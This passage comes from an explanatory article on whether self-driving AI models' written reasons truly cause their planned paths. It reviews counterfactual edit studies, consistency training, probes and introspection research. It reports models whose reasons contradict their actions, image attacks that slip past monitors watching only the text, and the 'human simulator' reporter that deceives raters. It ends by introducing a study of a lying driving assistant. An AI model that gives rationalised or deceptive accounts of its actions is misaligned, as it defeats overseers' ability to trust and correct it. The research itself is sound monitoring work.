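The scene appears in both factors on the right, so the path can depend on the reason, on the scene directly, or on both. If the network learned to ignore the reason, the second factor would reduce to P(path | scene), and the stated reasons would not change.

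The training data does not ensure that the model's stated reasons are the real causes of its decisions. NVIDIA started with recorded drives. Labellers, some human and some AI, chose each driving decision from a fixed list and noted what had caused it. They could cite only causes visible before the decision and had to leave out vague ones such as sunny weather. These rules improve the explanations, but the labellers were still inferring causes from video, so a model that imitates them learns to write plausible reasons that may not reflect how it made its own decision.

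NVIDIA therefore adds *reinforcement learning*, a further round of training that rewards good outputs, including agreement between the sentence and the path. The company reports that this improved "reasoning-action consistency" by 37%, and the quality of the reasoning by 45% as scored by another AI model. A 37% improvement can still leave consistency low. Training can also raise consistency by changing either the path to match the sentence or the sentence to match the path, and only the first makes the sentence a cause of the driving.

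NVIDIA says in its product summary that the stated reasons make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable", and it lists spoken explanations for passengers as one use. Tang and colleagues, researchers at NVIDIA, are more cautious and count keeping a model's actions faithfully tied to its reasoning among the field's central obstacles.

### Predicting the path from the sentence

A passenger who hears "stopping for the red light" mainly wants to know whether the car will stop. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, measured how well Alpamayo's sentences predict this. They gave the sentences from 1,181 driving clips to a separate language model, which had to guess from the text alone whether the planned path came to rest within 6.4 seconds. Their percentages imply these counts:

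| | Path comes to rest | Path keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence read as "will stop" | 243 | 139 |
| Sentence read as "will keep moving" | 46 | 753 |

The guesses were right for 84.3% of the clips. Guessing "will keep moving" every time would have been right for 75.5%, so the overall score flatters the sentences somewhat. The likelihood ratio is a better measure:

(243 ÷ 289) ÷ (139 ÷ 892) = 0.84 ÷ 0.16, or about 5.4

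A sentence that seems to describe a stop is about five times as likely when the planned path stops as when it doesn't, and it raises the chance of a stop from 24% to 64%. The sentence is therefore useful evidence of what the car plans to do. The true link may be stronger, because the separate language model may have misread some sentences and a car braking for a distant red light may still be rolling after 6.4 seconds.

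The sentences are too general to predict much more than this. The 1,181 clips shared only 258 different sentences. The most common one, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is directly ahead in our lane", accompanied 245 paths that ranged from 10 to 208 metres in length. For 36.9% of the clips, the same sentence also appeared with the opposite outcome.

None of this shows that the sentence causes the stop. A red light could lead the language model to write "stop" and separately lead the action expert to plan a stop, so the two would agree even if the sentence had no effect on the planned path.

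### Changing the reason and keeping the scene

To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to change the sentence while the cameras show the same thing. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models:

- **Alpamayo-R1** and its successor **Alpamayo-1.5**, which work as described above.
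- **AutoVLA**, which writes out a structured chain of reasoning and then outputs the path from the same network, as a series of coded movements.
- **ORION**, which answers several rounds of questions about the scene. Its planner receives a numerical summary from the language model instead of the text.

They had to leave out a fifth candidate, OmniDrive, because its planner does not use the reasoning at all.

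Each model first wrote its own reason. The researchers then replaced that text with an edited version and had the model plan again from the same images. They used five edits:

| Edit | What replaces the stated decision |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | A row of dots of the same length |
| Swap | A decision from another scene |
| Negate | A standard denial, for example that the way is clear and there is no need to stop |
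| Mistake | A rewrite with a different decision, for example "nudge right" for "nudge left" |

Delete and Filler test whether the path depends on having any text, while Swap, Negate and Mistake test whether it depends on what the text means.

A network may also react to a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore paraphrased each reason as well, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

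Δ(edit) = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. Suppose, with invented figures, that "nudge right" moves a path by 0.9 metres on average and a rewording with the same meaning moves it by 0.3. The change of meaning then accounts for the other 0.6 metres.

To judge whether 0.6 metres is a lot, the researchers blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved. Alpamayo-1.5's path moved 3.28 metres, so a shift of 0.6 metres would be 18% of the camera effect. Here are the actual results on that scale, calculated from the study's average shifts. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are two collections of recorded driving scenes.

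| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Negate | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

Removing the stated reason changed AutoVLA's path more than making it false. The network seems to depend more on having some text in that position than on what the text says. Reversing the decision in ORION's text changed its path no more than paraphrasing the text did, which is less surprising because ORION's planner never receives the text.

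Alpamayo-1.5 is the only model whose path responded clearly to all three changes in the meaning of its stated reason. Deleting the reason changed the path little, no more than rewording it did, but a false reason could make the model plan a different one. The stated reason can therefore influence the driving, but the driving doesn't normally depend on it.

### How to read 19%

The effect of a sentence looks small when compared with the effect of blanking the cameras, because blanking them removes the road, the traffic and the lights, whereas a sentence concerns one decision. In Alpamayo-1.5, the Mistake edit moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could easily decide whether a car clears a parked truck. It might be fairer to compare the shift with the distance between the paths a model plans when it actually passes on the left and on the right.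 If those paths are two metres apart, a two-metre shift is as large as the sentence calls for.

A weak response to an edited reason can be safer. The Negate edit can change the stated reason to "the way is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, and a car that followed the text would hit the pedestrian unless the images overrode it. But the more the images override the reason, the less the reason explains the car's path, so a developer can't build a model that strictly follows the text and also stays safe when the text is wrong.

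The results also bear on NVIDIA's consistency training. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 went through only the first, supervised stage of training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. The newer model's more regular response to meaning fits NVIDIA's claim. The study describes reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two models, but NVIDIA's summary also lists a newer language model inside Alpamayo-1.5, so the more regular response may not come from reinforcement learning alone.

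### Removing an object from the scene

Manalu and colleagues also ran the counterfactual test that the first section illustrated with a stop at a crosswalk. They picked an object cited in the model's reason, such as a stopped truck, erased it from every camera frame, and had the model write a new reason and plan a new path.

The erasing had to be convincing because a leftover shadow or tail-light glow could still reveal the object. Five people rated three image-editing programs, and the researchers used the highest-rated one, which averaged 4.61 out of 5. They discarded scenes with visible traces, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

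In all of these scenes, the models stopped citing the object once it was erased. This is the study's most favorable result on the models' honesty about their surroundings. When a model gives a truck as its reason, that is good evidence that the cameras show a truck, since the model stops citing the truck when it is erased.

The paths did not always follow the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a truck blocking the left of the lane. With the truck gone, its output described nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path was almost the same as before. The researchers found such cases by inspecting the outputs and do not say how common they were.

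### Left or right?

In the study's simplest check, which required no editing, the researchers took the scenes where a model's stated reason committed it to the left or the right and looked at which side its planned path ended on.

| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 metres |
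| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 metres |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 metres |

Tossing a coin for 155 scenes would give about 77 matches, and six more or fewer would be normal. By this measure, the word "left" in an Alpamayo reason doesn't help predict where the car will go.

But the measure may understate how often the car follows Alpamayo's stated decisions. Many of its sideways decisions are nudges, which NVIDIA's labelling rules define as either a temporary offset within the lane to gain clearance or a brief crossing of the line followed by a return to the original lane. A car that moves half a metre left around a parked van and then returns to the middle has carried out the stated decision, but its endpoint after 6.4 seconds doesn't show the nudge.

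The bend of the road can then decide the result. Alpamayo gives its path in coordinates fixed to the car's position and heading at the start. If the researchers used those coordinates for the endpoint, a bend counts as sideways movement:

distance covered at 30 mph in 6.4 seconds = about 86 metres

sideways shift on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres = 86² ÷ (2 × 1,000) = about 3.7 metres

Drivers would barely notice a bend that gentle, but it moves the endpoint seven times as far as a half-metre nudge. On a road that curves right, the test would count a left nudge as a contradiction even if the car had announced a left nudge. Temporary nudges on roads that bend both ways would produce roughly the figures in the table even if Alpamayo made every nudge it announced. A better test would measure the car's greatest distance from the middle of its lane, or count only turns and lane changes.

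AutoVLA's 93% agreement between stated direction and path should be interpreted cautiously for a different reason. Its endpoints lie seven metres apart, so many of the stated directions were probably turns or lane changes, which this measure captures well. But AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction with each scene. If that instruction already includes "turn left", the reason and the path could both come from the instruction. That would explain why they agree so often, yet the path hardly changes when someone replaces the stated decision with another. In that case, AutoVLA's reasons are poor evidence of why the car takes a path, even though they are a good guide to where it will go.

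### Can a model drive well without its reasons?

Manalu and colleagues describe earlier work by Xurui Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning, camera images and text about the situation. The models still planned well without the reasoning and even without the images, but planned worse without the text. Song's team concluded that written reasoning may be a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator", meaning that the models may not need it to plan, and called this the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

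Their experiment compares models that were trained differently, so it shows that a model can learn to drive without reasons, but not whether a model that writes reasons uses them. The edits by Manalu and colleagues test that directly, and the results differ by model. The hypothesis fits ORION well and AutoVLA fairly well, but it is too strong for Alpamayo-1.5, whose path did change with the meaning of the text.

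*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that answer questions about causes correctly also plan correctly. It sorts what the cameras show by its effect on the car. At a junction, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian at the kerb has no effect yet but would if she stepped out. A van parked out of the way has no effect. The models answer questions such as what the car would do if the light were red, and for some of these they also plan a path.

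Ten of the 13 models were driving models. The best of the 13 answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across models, accuracy on the questions showed no significant correlation with accuracy on the paths, though with so few models only a strong correlation would have shown up, so a modest one remains possible. When given a hypothetical change to the scene, the models either overreacted or kept to nearly the same path as before. Chembu and colleagues also found that driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on these questions than the general-purpose models they came from, so training them to drive seems to have made them worse at explaining driving.

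### Disturbed and altered images

A change in the stated reason can still work as a warning. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on nearly 2,000 clips with eight kinds of disturbance to its sensor input. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the disturbance changed the stated reason, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. An alarm that sounds whenever the reason changes would therefore catch many of the largest shifts in path.

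A car on the road could not use that alarm directly, because it has no undisturbed image to compare with. And 4.1 metres is more than the width of a typical lane, so an unchanged reason is only weak reassurance. It offers none against an attacker. Feng and colleagues found that small, deliberate changes to the camera images can alter Alpamayo's planned path, even enough to cause a collision, without changing a word of the stated reason, so anyone monitoring only the text would miss the attack.

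### Training a model to match its words

Some researchers have tried to correct these failures through training. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first examined how ordinary reinforcement learning had changed Alpamayo. A human annotator compared the model's reasons before and after that training in 200 scenes. The paths often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the driving did not improve because of better reasons.

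The team then set out what a faithful reason, one that reflects what produced the action, would require of a driving model. In their scheme the model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then plans a path:

scene → description → justification → decision → path

A model is strictly faithful if each step depends only on the one before it. Changing "keep lane" to "turn right" must then produce a right turn, because the images can affect the path only through the words. No model in this section meets that standard, and a good one probably couldn't. A few words can't convey the exact distance to a kerb, so a planner that worked from the words alone would drive badly.

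Strict faithfulness is also hard to test during training, since someone would have to keep overwriting steps. Foutter and colleagues therefore train for something weaker, *consistency*. They check five pairs: each of the four arrows above, and also whether the path carries out the justification. Each check R is 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the score for the whole output is the product:

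F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

A single inconsistency makes F zero. The team proves that consistency is necessary for strict faithfulness but not sufficient:

- **Necessary.** If each step depends only on the one before, everything relevant in it must come from there. A perfect judge would then find every pair consistent, so F = 1. An output with F = 0 therefore can't come from a strictly faithful model.
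- **Not sufficient.** Imagine a model that computes its path straight from the images, while another part of it writes a description, a justification and a decision that fit the path. All five checks pass, but deleting the text would change nothing.

To do the checking, the team trained a small model called Pinocchio on judgements by Google's Gemini, which had matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio then supplied part of the reward while the driving model was trained on about 100,000 scenes. The results below come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, which was not in the training data. Path error is the average distance between the model's path and the one an expert driver took.

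| Training | Outputs consistent in all five checks | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 27.7% | 6.12 metres |
| Plus a reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 metres |
| Plus a judge that compares the reasoning with an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 metres |
| Plus rewards for accurate paths and from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 metres |

Compared with training only for accurate paths, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points but made the paths about 15 centimetres less accurate. It was only four points more consistent than the judge method, which is similar to NVIDIA's. Pinocchio was better at matching the path to the words, while the judge method was better at matching the words to the scene. Gemini's judgments were used both to train Pinocchio and to score the results, which gave Pinocchio an advantage. Even so, nearly four in ten of its outputs contained an inconsistency.

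The team also added hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars to 66 images. The Pinocchio-trained model's reasons and paths both responded to the hazard in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They report this as 1.6 times as often, but it is five scenes against three, far too few to show a difference. The paths alone are better evidence, since the Pinocchio-trained model planned a suitable response in 31.8% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 15.4%. In one scene Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

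Consistency training, which teaches a model to make its words match its path, helps passengers even if the stated reasons remain rationalisations, because a car that announces it will yield is then more likely to yield. It helps investigators less, because the model's account of a crash will contain fewer contradictions that might reveal a cause other than the one it gives.

### Giving stated facts a veto

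Engineers can also build a planner in which certain words have a fixed effect, instead of training the model to follow its words. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, November 2026) tested such a design in simulation. An existing planner proposes 32 paths. A separate language model that accepts images fills in a fact sheet with details such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and the gap to the vehicle ahead. An ordinary program then uses the sheet to reject any path that breaks one of five rules. For instance, the car must not cross the stop line at a red light, and must keep at least half a metre from other road users. The car follows the planner's highest-ranked remaining path, or its original choice if none remain.

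When the program rejects a path, it records the rule and the fact responsible. "Rejected because of the red light" is then faithful by design, because the rule would not have rejected the path without the entry for the red light. Waymo's separate safety check, described in the first section, can also block a path, but this program bases its rejections on a written statement that a person can compare with the video.

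A reason can accurately report why the program acted and still be false. The program changed the path in 1,221 frames of a difficult test set, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of them. In the rest, the program truthfully recorded what it had acted on, such as a red light, but the simulator did not confirm the violation. The language model also missed about a third of the red lights in real camera images. These errors leave no record, because a light that isn't on the sheet can't trigger a rule.

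Whether the facts improved the driving is uncertain. On a scale that runs to 100 and combines safety, progress and comfort, the results on the difficult test set were:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fact check against no fact check | +2.4 | 0.1 to 4.7 |
| Fact check against the same check with facts from another scene | +3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Fact check against changing the same frames without using facts | +2.0 | −0.1 to 4.2 |
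| Check with exact facts against changing the same frames without using facts | +3.6 | 1.7 to 5.6 |

The third comparison matters most because the planner did badly in many of these scenes, so switching to its second choice might have helped whatever the reason for the switch. The interval includes zero, so the facts themselves may have contributed nothing. The benefit is clear when exact facts are taken from the map and the annotations. The idea seems sound, but the fact sheets were not accurate enough. Oddly, further training that made the sheets more accurate on traffic lights and distant vehicles reduced the gain from 2.4 points to 1.2.

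Jain and colleagues also fed the same facts into two learned components, without specifying how the networks should use them. One component did use them, since it changed its choice in more than a third of the frames when the facts were missing. But neither component scored better with the facts than without, and nobody could tell which fact had led to which choice. Similarly, the text in Alpamayo-1.5 has an effect that an observer can't trace.

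This clarity limits what the veto can catch and explain. The five rules cover only hazards that someone thought to put on the sheet, so a mattress on the road might not appear. The record also shows only why the program rejected a path, not why the planner chose the one it drove.

### Research models and passenger cars

None of the sources describes any of these models driving paying passengers. Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA and ORION as published research models, and the Pinocchio and fact-check experiments used recorded or simulated scenes. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, but the published versions are meant to run in data centres. NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), lists researchers and autonomous-driving developers as the intended users. Manalu and colleagues did not test the newest version, Alpamayo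 2 Super, which came out in August 2026 and is more than three times as large.

Car makers can use Alpamayo to train a smaller model that can run in a vehicle, a process called *distillation*. As of August 2026, NVIDIA expected the first production cars with such models in late 2026 or early 2027. It had also counted more than 600,000 downloads of Alpamayo, but Marco Pavone, who heads its autonomous-vehicle research and co-supervised the Pinocchio study, warns against treating downloads as evidence of use in production cars.

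The results for the teacher may not hold for the smaller student model, which could learn to copy both the teacher's sentences and its paths well but lose whatever link there was between them. Some developers drop the text to save time. Tang and colleagues describe models that learn from written reasoning in training and then drive without writing any, so an explanation for a passenger would have to come from another program.

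Anyone with the published models can repeat the tests in this section. If a car maker keeps its distilled model private, outsiders can still compare what the car announces with what it does, but only the company, or someone it gives access to, can change the model's stated reason and see whether the path changes.

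## A concept explainer on a real car: reading the network instead of asking it

A driving model's written explanation is another output of its network, and it may have little effect on the car's path. Engineers can instead measure the internal activity from which the network computes the path. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), a team from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, tried this on a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They describe their work as the first real-world demonstration of explanations that are "causally faithful" to an autonomous vehicle's decisions.

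### How concepts attach to a planner

Motional's planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. In each scene it generates 146 candidate paths and summarises each one as a list of numbers. A final layer uses each list to score how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The numbers have no names, so an engineer cannot learn from them why one path scored highest.

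Kenny and colleagues replaced the final layer with two new ones and called the result a Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net:

Original planner: path in its scene → unnamed numbers → score

CW-Net: path in its scene → unnamed numbers → concepts → score

A concept is a type of situation with a label in the training data, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to another vehicle" (within three metres). One new layer learned to predict the labels, and the other learned to score the paths from the concepts so that the original planner's choice ranked highest. The team left the rest of the network unchanged, and in simulation CW-Net drove about as well as the original, with differences below 1%.

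The score depends on the path only through the concepts, which is why the team calls the explanations faithful.

The names of the concepts are less reliable than the numbers behind them. On held-out data, CW-Net recognised 81% of the cases in which the car was close to another vehicle, but only 10% of its "close" detections were right. For stopped vehicles ahead, the figures were 89% and 20%, and for cyclists 42% and roughly zero. The reported accuracy for each of these concepts matches the average of the two percentages, so it isn't accuracy in the usual sense. Yet CW-Net apparently chose the same path as the original planner about 94% of the time. With concepts this poor, it could hardly have matched the planner so closely if each number meant only what its name suggests. The numbers probably contain further information about the path, which the scoring layer uses and the driver can't see.

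The display also omits the concepts for the paths the car rejected. If "Close to another vehicle" scores 90% for all 146 candidate paths, that score can't explain why the car chose one over the others. As with the Austin detour, a proper answer has to include the rejected alternative as well.

### Three surprises for the safety driver

The team ran its tests on a closed course or a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel and an engineer and a researcher on board. The dashboard showed a map with the detected objects, the planned path and the concepts as percentages. In three situations the driver's first idea of what the planner was doing was wrong:

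| What the car did | Driver's first idea | What the display showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped repeatedly just before a pickup and drop-off area | The area made it stop | A high value for "Close to another vehicle" | The driver moved the car away from some parked cars; the value fell and the car drove on |
| Stopped beside a traffic cone | The cone made it stop | A peak in "Approaching stopped vehicle", with no vehicle there | The team removed the cone, and the car stopped at the same place |
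| Stopped for a cyclist | The planner was reacting to the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" below 1% | Later analysis showed that a rule-based backup system had stopped the car |

The cyclist test is the best argument for a display of this kind. The car stopped safely every time, so its behaviour gave no cause for concern, but the low reading led the driver to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. This caution was justified because, although the perception system had detected the cyclist, the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. The reading alone did not prove this, since a concept that performed so badly in testing could have stayed low even if the planner had handled cyclists well.

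Removing the cone was a counterfactual test that ruled out the cone as the cause, but it did not show that an imaginary stopped vehicle caused the braking. To show that, the team would have had to lower the stopped-vehicle number inside the network and see whether the car still stopped. This test matters because the concept can be active when something else causes the braking. In a fourth incident, which the team left out of its main results, the car again braked for no visible reason while the stopped-vehicle concept was active, but further analysis traced the braking to a failure in the part that generates candidate paths. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Motional has not released the model's weights or the videos.

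The displayed concept could not have caused the stop at the parked cars, because the team used a variant of CW-Net in which the original planner drives and the concept layer only runs alongside it. Moving the car may also have changed its position relative to the pickup area, so the test does not cleanly separate the driver's explanation from the one displayed.

### The online study

Since the road tests covered only three situations, with one driver at the wheel each time, the team recreated them in an online study where 120 US residents watched videos of the incidents. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, and the other saw a generic sentence about how the car had learned from human experts. Participants then rated their agreement with the driver's first, wrong idea on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one.

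But participants didn't have to predict what the car would do next, although the team claims better prediction as the main benefit. The study also included the fourth incident, where the explanation pointed to the wrong cause. There too, people who saw the explanation agreed significantly less with the driver's idea. So the ratings measure whether an explanation changes people's minds, and even a wrong explanation can do that.

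### Present in the network, but is it used?

The concept layer that ran alongside the planner at the parked cars works like a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. To build one for pedestrians, they feed the network many images with and without a pedestrian and record the activity a₁, a₂, … aₙ each time. They then look for weights that make the sum

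w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

positive when there is a pedestrian and negative when there isn't. If the formula also works on new images, the activity contains the information.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, built probes for six small models that answer questions about traffic images, including one fine-tuned for driving. The probes were trained on simulated images that differed in a single detail, such as whether a pedestrian was there. They detected the pedestrian almost perfectly up to 20 metres away, but less well at 30 to 50 metres. On 168 real street images, they were right 82 to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

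Sometimes a probe could find information that the model failed to use in its answer. With a truck five metres ahead, a probe on the last layer of one model could tell almost perfectly which of the truck's indicators was on, while the model's answers were close to guessing. An engineer using the probe would therefore get a better answer about the indicator than a passenger who asked the model. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a *cognitive failure*. In a *perceptual failure*, the information never reaches the last layer in a form that a probe can read.

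A successful probe still doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose, as an invented example, that a planner computes its braking from two internal numbers, *v* for a vehicle ahead and *c* for a cyclist:

braking = 3*v* + 0*c*

A probe could read *c* perfectly and display "cyclist detected", but the car would brake no harder for a cyclist. Testing for this means changing *c*, running the rest of the planner and comparing the results. Raising *v* by 0.5 adds 1.5 to the braking, while raising *c* adds nothing. Researchers call such a change *steering* when they raise or lower the activity, and *patching* when they replace it with another value, such as its average.

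Theodoridis and colleagues steered their models along the directions the probes had found. After steering, a model that had described a person crossing the road left the person out of its description of the same scene, and the rest stayed largely accurate. This is good evidence that the model uses the information along these directions when it writes descriptions. The models only write text, so the study could not test braking.

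### Interventions inside driving planners

Two studies from 2026 made such changes inside planners that drive directly from camera images. Both used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the planner's activity as a combination of a few features from a longer list. It is trained without labels, and researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the scenes that activate them most.

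In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) examined a planner called GTRS, which gives each candidate path separate scores for criteria such as collisions and traffic lights. In one scene, a feature for the yellow road markings at left turns was highly active although the car was going straight, and it counted against the path the planner chose. A display that just listed the most active features would have presented it as a reason for that path.

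Motzkus and Bernhard also replaced features with their average values to see which scores changed. Features for a vehicle ahead influenced the traffic-light score. In the training data, a vehicle close in front often means a junction or a red light, so the planner had learned to use the vehicle as a sign of either. An explanation such as "stopping for the red light" could therefore be partly false even at a real red light. The planner may also be less reliable at a red light with no vehicle in front.

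In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that uses a front camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. They grouped the planner's features without using the instruction, and the groups matched the instruction in 98.3% of scenes. This match is less impressive because the planner receives the instruction as an input. About two thirds of the variation in the features came from the instruction and the recent motion, and only a third involved the image.

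Their stricter test measured how each feature responded when they edited the image to give the car a reason to stop, for instance by turning a green light red, and how the planned braking changed when they amplified that feature directly. If the planner brakes because of the features that respond to the red light, the two measurements should point the same way. They did so in 61% of cases, against about 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so one measurement accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. A feature's response to a red light is therefore a poor guide to whether that feature makes the car brake.

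Gagvani and colleagues also found that the planner's features contained information its scores did not fully use. They trained a small add-on to correct the scores using those features, which reduced the error of the chosen path by 3.44%. In one example, the original planner would have accelerated the car into a junction against a red light, while the corrected planner would have kept it where it was. Like the GTRS study, this work used recorded drives, so it does not show what happens when a changed feature alters the path and the new path alters the camera's view.

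Similar work on vision-language-action models is at an earlier stage. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects from camera images and compares Alpamayo's activity layer by layer, to locate where the network registers the object. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ask what a probe on such a model should measure. A passenger cares less about the gap to the vehicle in front now than about the gap after the car has followed its planned path. Their probe therefore uses different weights for each candidate path:

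gap after the path = w₁(path)a₁ + w₂(path)a₂ + … + wₙ(path)aₙ

The team proves that, for a broad class of physical systems, some form of internal activity exists that such a probe can read, but does not prove that training produces it. In a test on a robot-control model called OpenVLA-OFT, simple probing and steering remained competitive with more flexible methods, but nobody has reported the same test on a car.

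### When raters can't check the answer

Passengers would want sentences rather than feature lists. A developer could train a *reporter*, a component that reads the driving network's activity and answers questions, by having people rate its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might fail. It considers a system that predicts what its cameras will show. The system may have inferred facts that no image reveals, including that somebody has tampered with a camera, and the problem is how to train it to report them.

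Suppose a car's front camera freezes and keeps sending a picture of an empty lane. The driving network compares the picture with radar and wheel data and detects both the fault and an obstacle ahead. The raters see only the video. Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* reads the obstacle from the network's activity and reports it. A *human simulator* uses the same activity to predict what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that the lane is clear.

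Wherever the video shows the truth, the two give the same answers. Suppose that people rate 1,000 rides, and that in ten of them the video is misleading and the raters don't notice:

| | 990 rides with accurate video | 10 rides with misleading video | Answers the raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | True, marked right | True, marked wrong | 990 |
| Human simulator | True, marked right | False, marked right | 1,000 |

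Training for approval favours the human simulator, which fails exactly when the passenger needs a warning. Leaving out the ten rides would only produce a tie, and someone would first have to identify them. Giving the raters radar data as well would help them detect frozen cameras, but not faults that also make the radar data wrong.

Developers can test for this by creating cases in which they know the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually still found the correct answer, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful prompts. Similarly, a car maker could freeze a camera's feed on a test track and compare the reporter's answer with the facts. But a reporter could learn to answer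 correctly about the faults that engineers think of and still simulate raters for all the others.

Even a perfect direct translator would repeat the network's mistakes, such as the Cruise car's software wrongly registering a side impact in San Francisco.

### Can a model report its own internal state?

Asking the model would be simpler, provided its answer depended on its internal state. Researchers test whether this is true of language models by *concept injection*. They add the activity pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to the model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything unusual. In control trials they ask the same question without injecting anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. The models may have made up other details, such as that the concept seemed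 "overly intense".

Naming an injected concept is less impressive than detecting the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that a model with a "bread" pattern added near its output can easily produce the word "bread". Detection is harder because the model has to answer yes when there is an injection and no when there isn't. The study therefore credits a model with introspective awareness only if it detects injections more often than it raises false alarms. Of 500 concepts, 242 reached the study's threshold for success, which was a detection rate of 32%.

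The wording of a question can greatly affect a model's answer. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model's most likely answer was at first "no" whether or not the researchers had injected a concept. When they explained how a model might access its earlier internal states, detection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. The researchers also found signs of detection in the middle layers when the answer contained none, much as the probe could read the truck's indicator when the model could not.

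A vehicle with this detection rate would give poor reassurance. It would miss 60% of internal faults, so the likelihood ratio of a "nothing unusual" message would be 0.6 at best. If 1% of rides had a fault, the message would lower the chance of a fault only to about 0.6%, compared with 0.2% for the monitoring system in the first section.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the intervention test to these self-reports. It measures how often three openly available models gave the correct position of an injected concept, before and after the researchers disabled the ten top-ranked internal components:

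| Model | "Introspective" concepts | The same, with ten components disabled | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 55% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 14% | 18% |

The study separates concepts a model can introspect on from those it can't, so the first column is not an overall success rate. In Qwen and Gemma, the correct answers depend heavily on a few identifiable components. In Llama, most of the correct answers survive without those components, so they must come largely from elsewhere in the network.

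None of these experiments used a driving model, but the published versions of Alpamayo would make such a test possible. A researcher could inject the pattern for a stopped vehicle while the cameras show an empty road, then check whether the written reason mentions a vehicle and whether the planned path slows down. Control trials would use no injection, or a meaningless pattern of the same strength. If the path slowed but the written reason stayed the same, the model would be responding to something its reason left out. If the reason mentioned a vehicle but the path stayed the same, the reason would reflect the network's internal state but not what controls the car. The experiment would not depend on raters' beliefs about the scene, because the researcher would know what had changed inside the network.

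## A driving assistant that lies: how people respond to false reports

Passengers have only a driving network's reports and can't check them against its internal workings, as researchers can. In several experiments, researchers put people in a similar position, deliberately gave them false or empty reports, and recorded whether they obeyed the machine and how much they trusted it afterwards.

### A false warning of police

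Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, ran a driving game at Georgia Tech with 341 people online and 20 in person. Players had to rush a friend to hospital and were told that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, a robotic assistant said that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the 20 mph limit, or the trip would take much longer.

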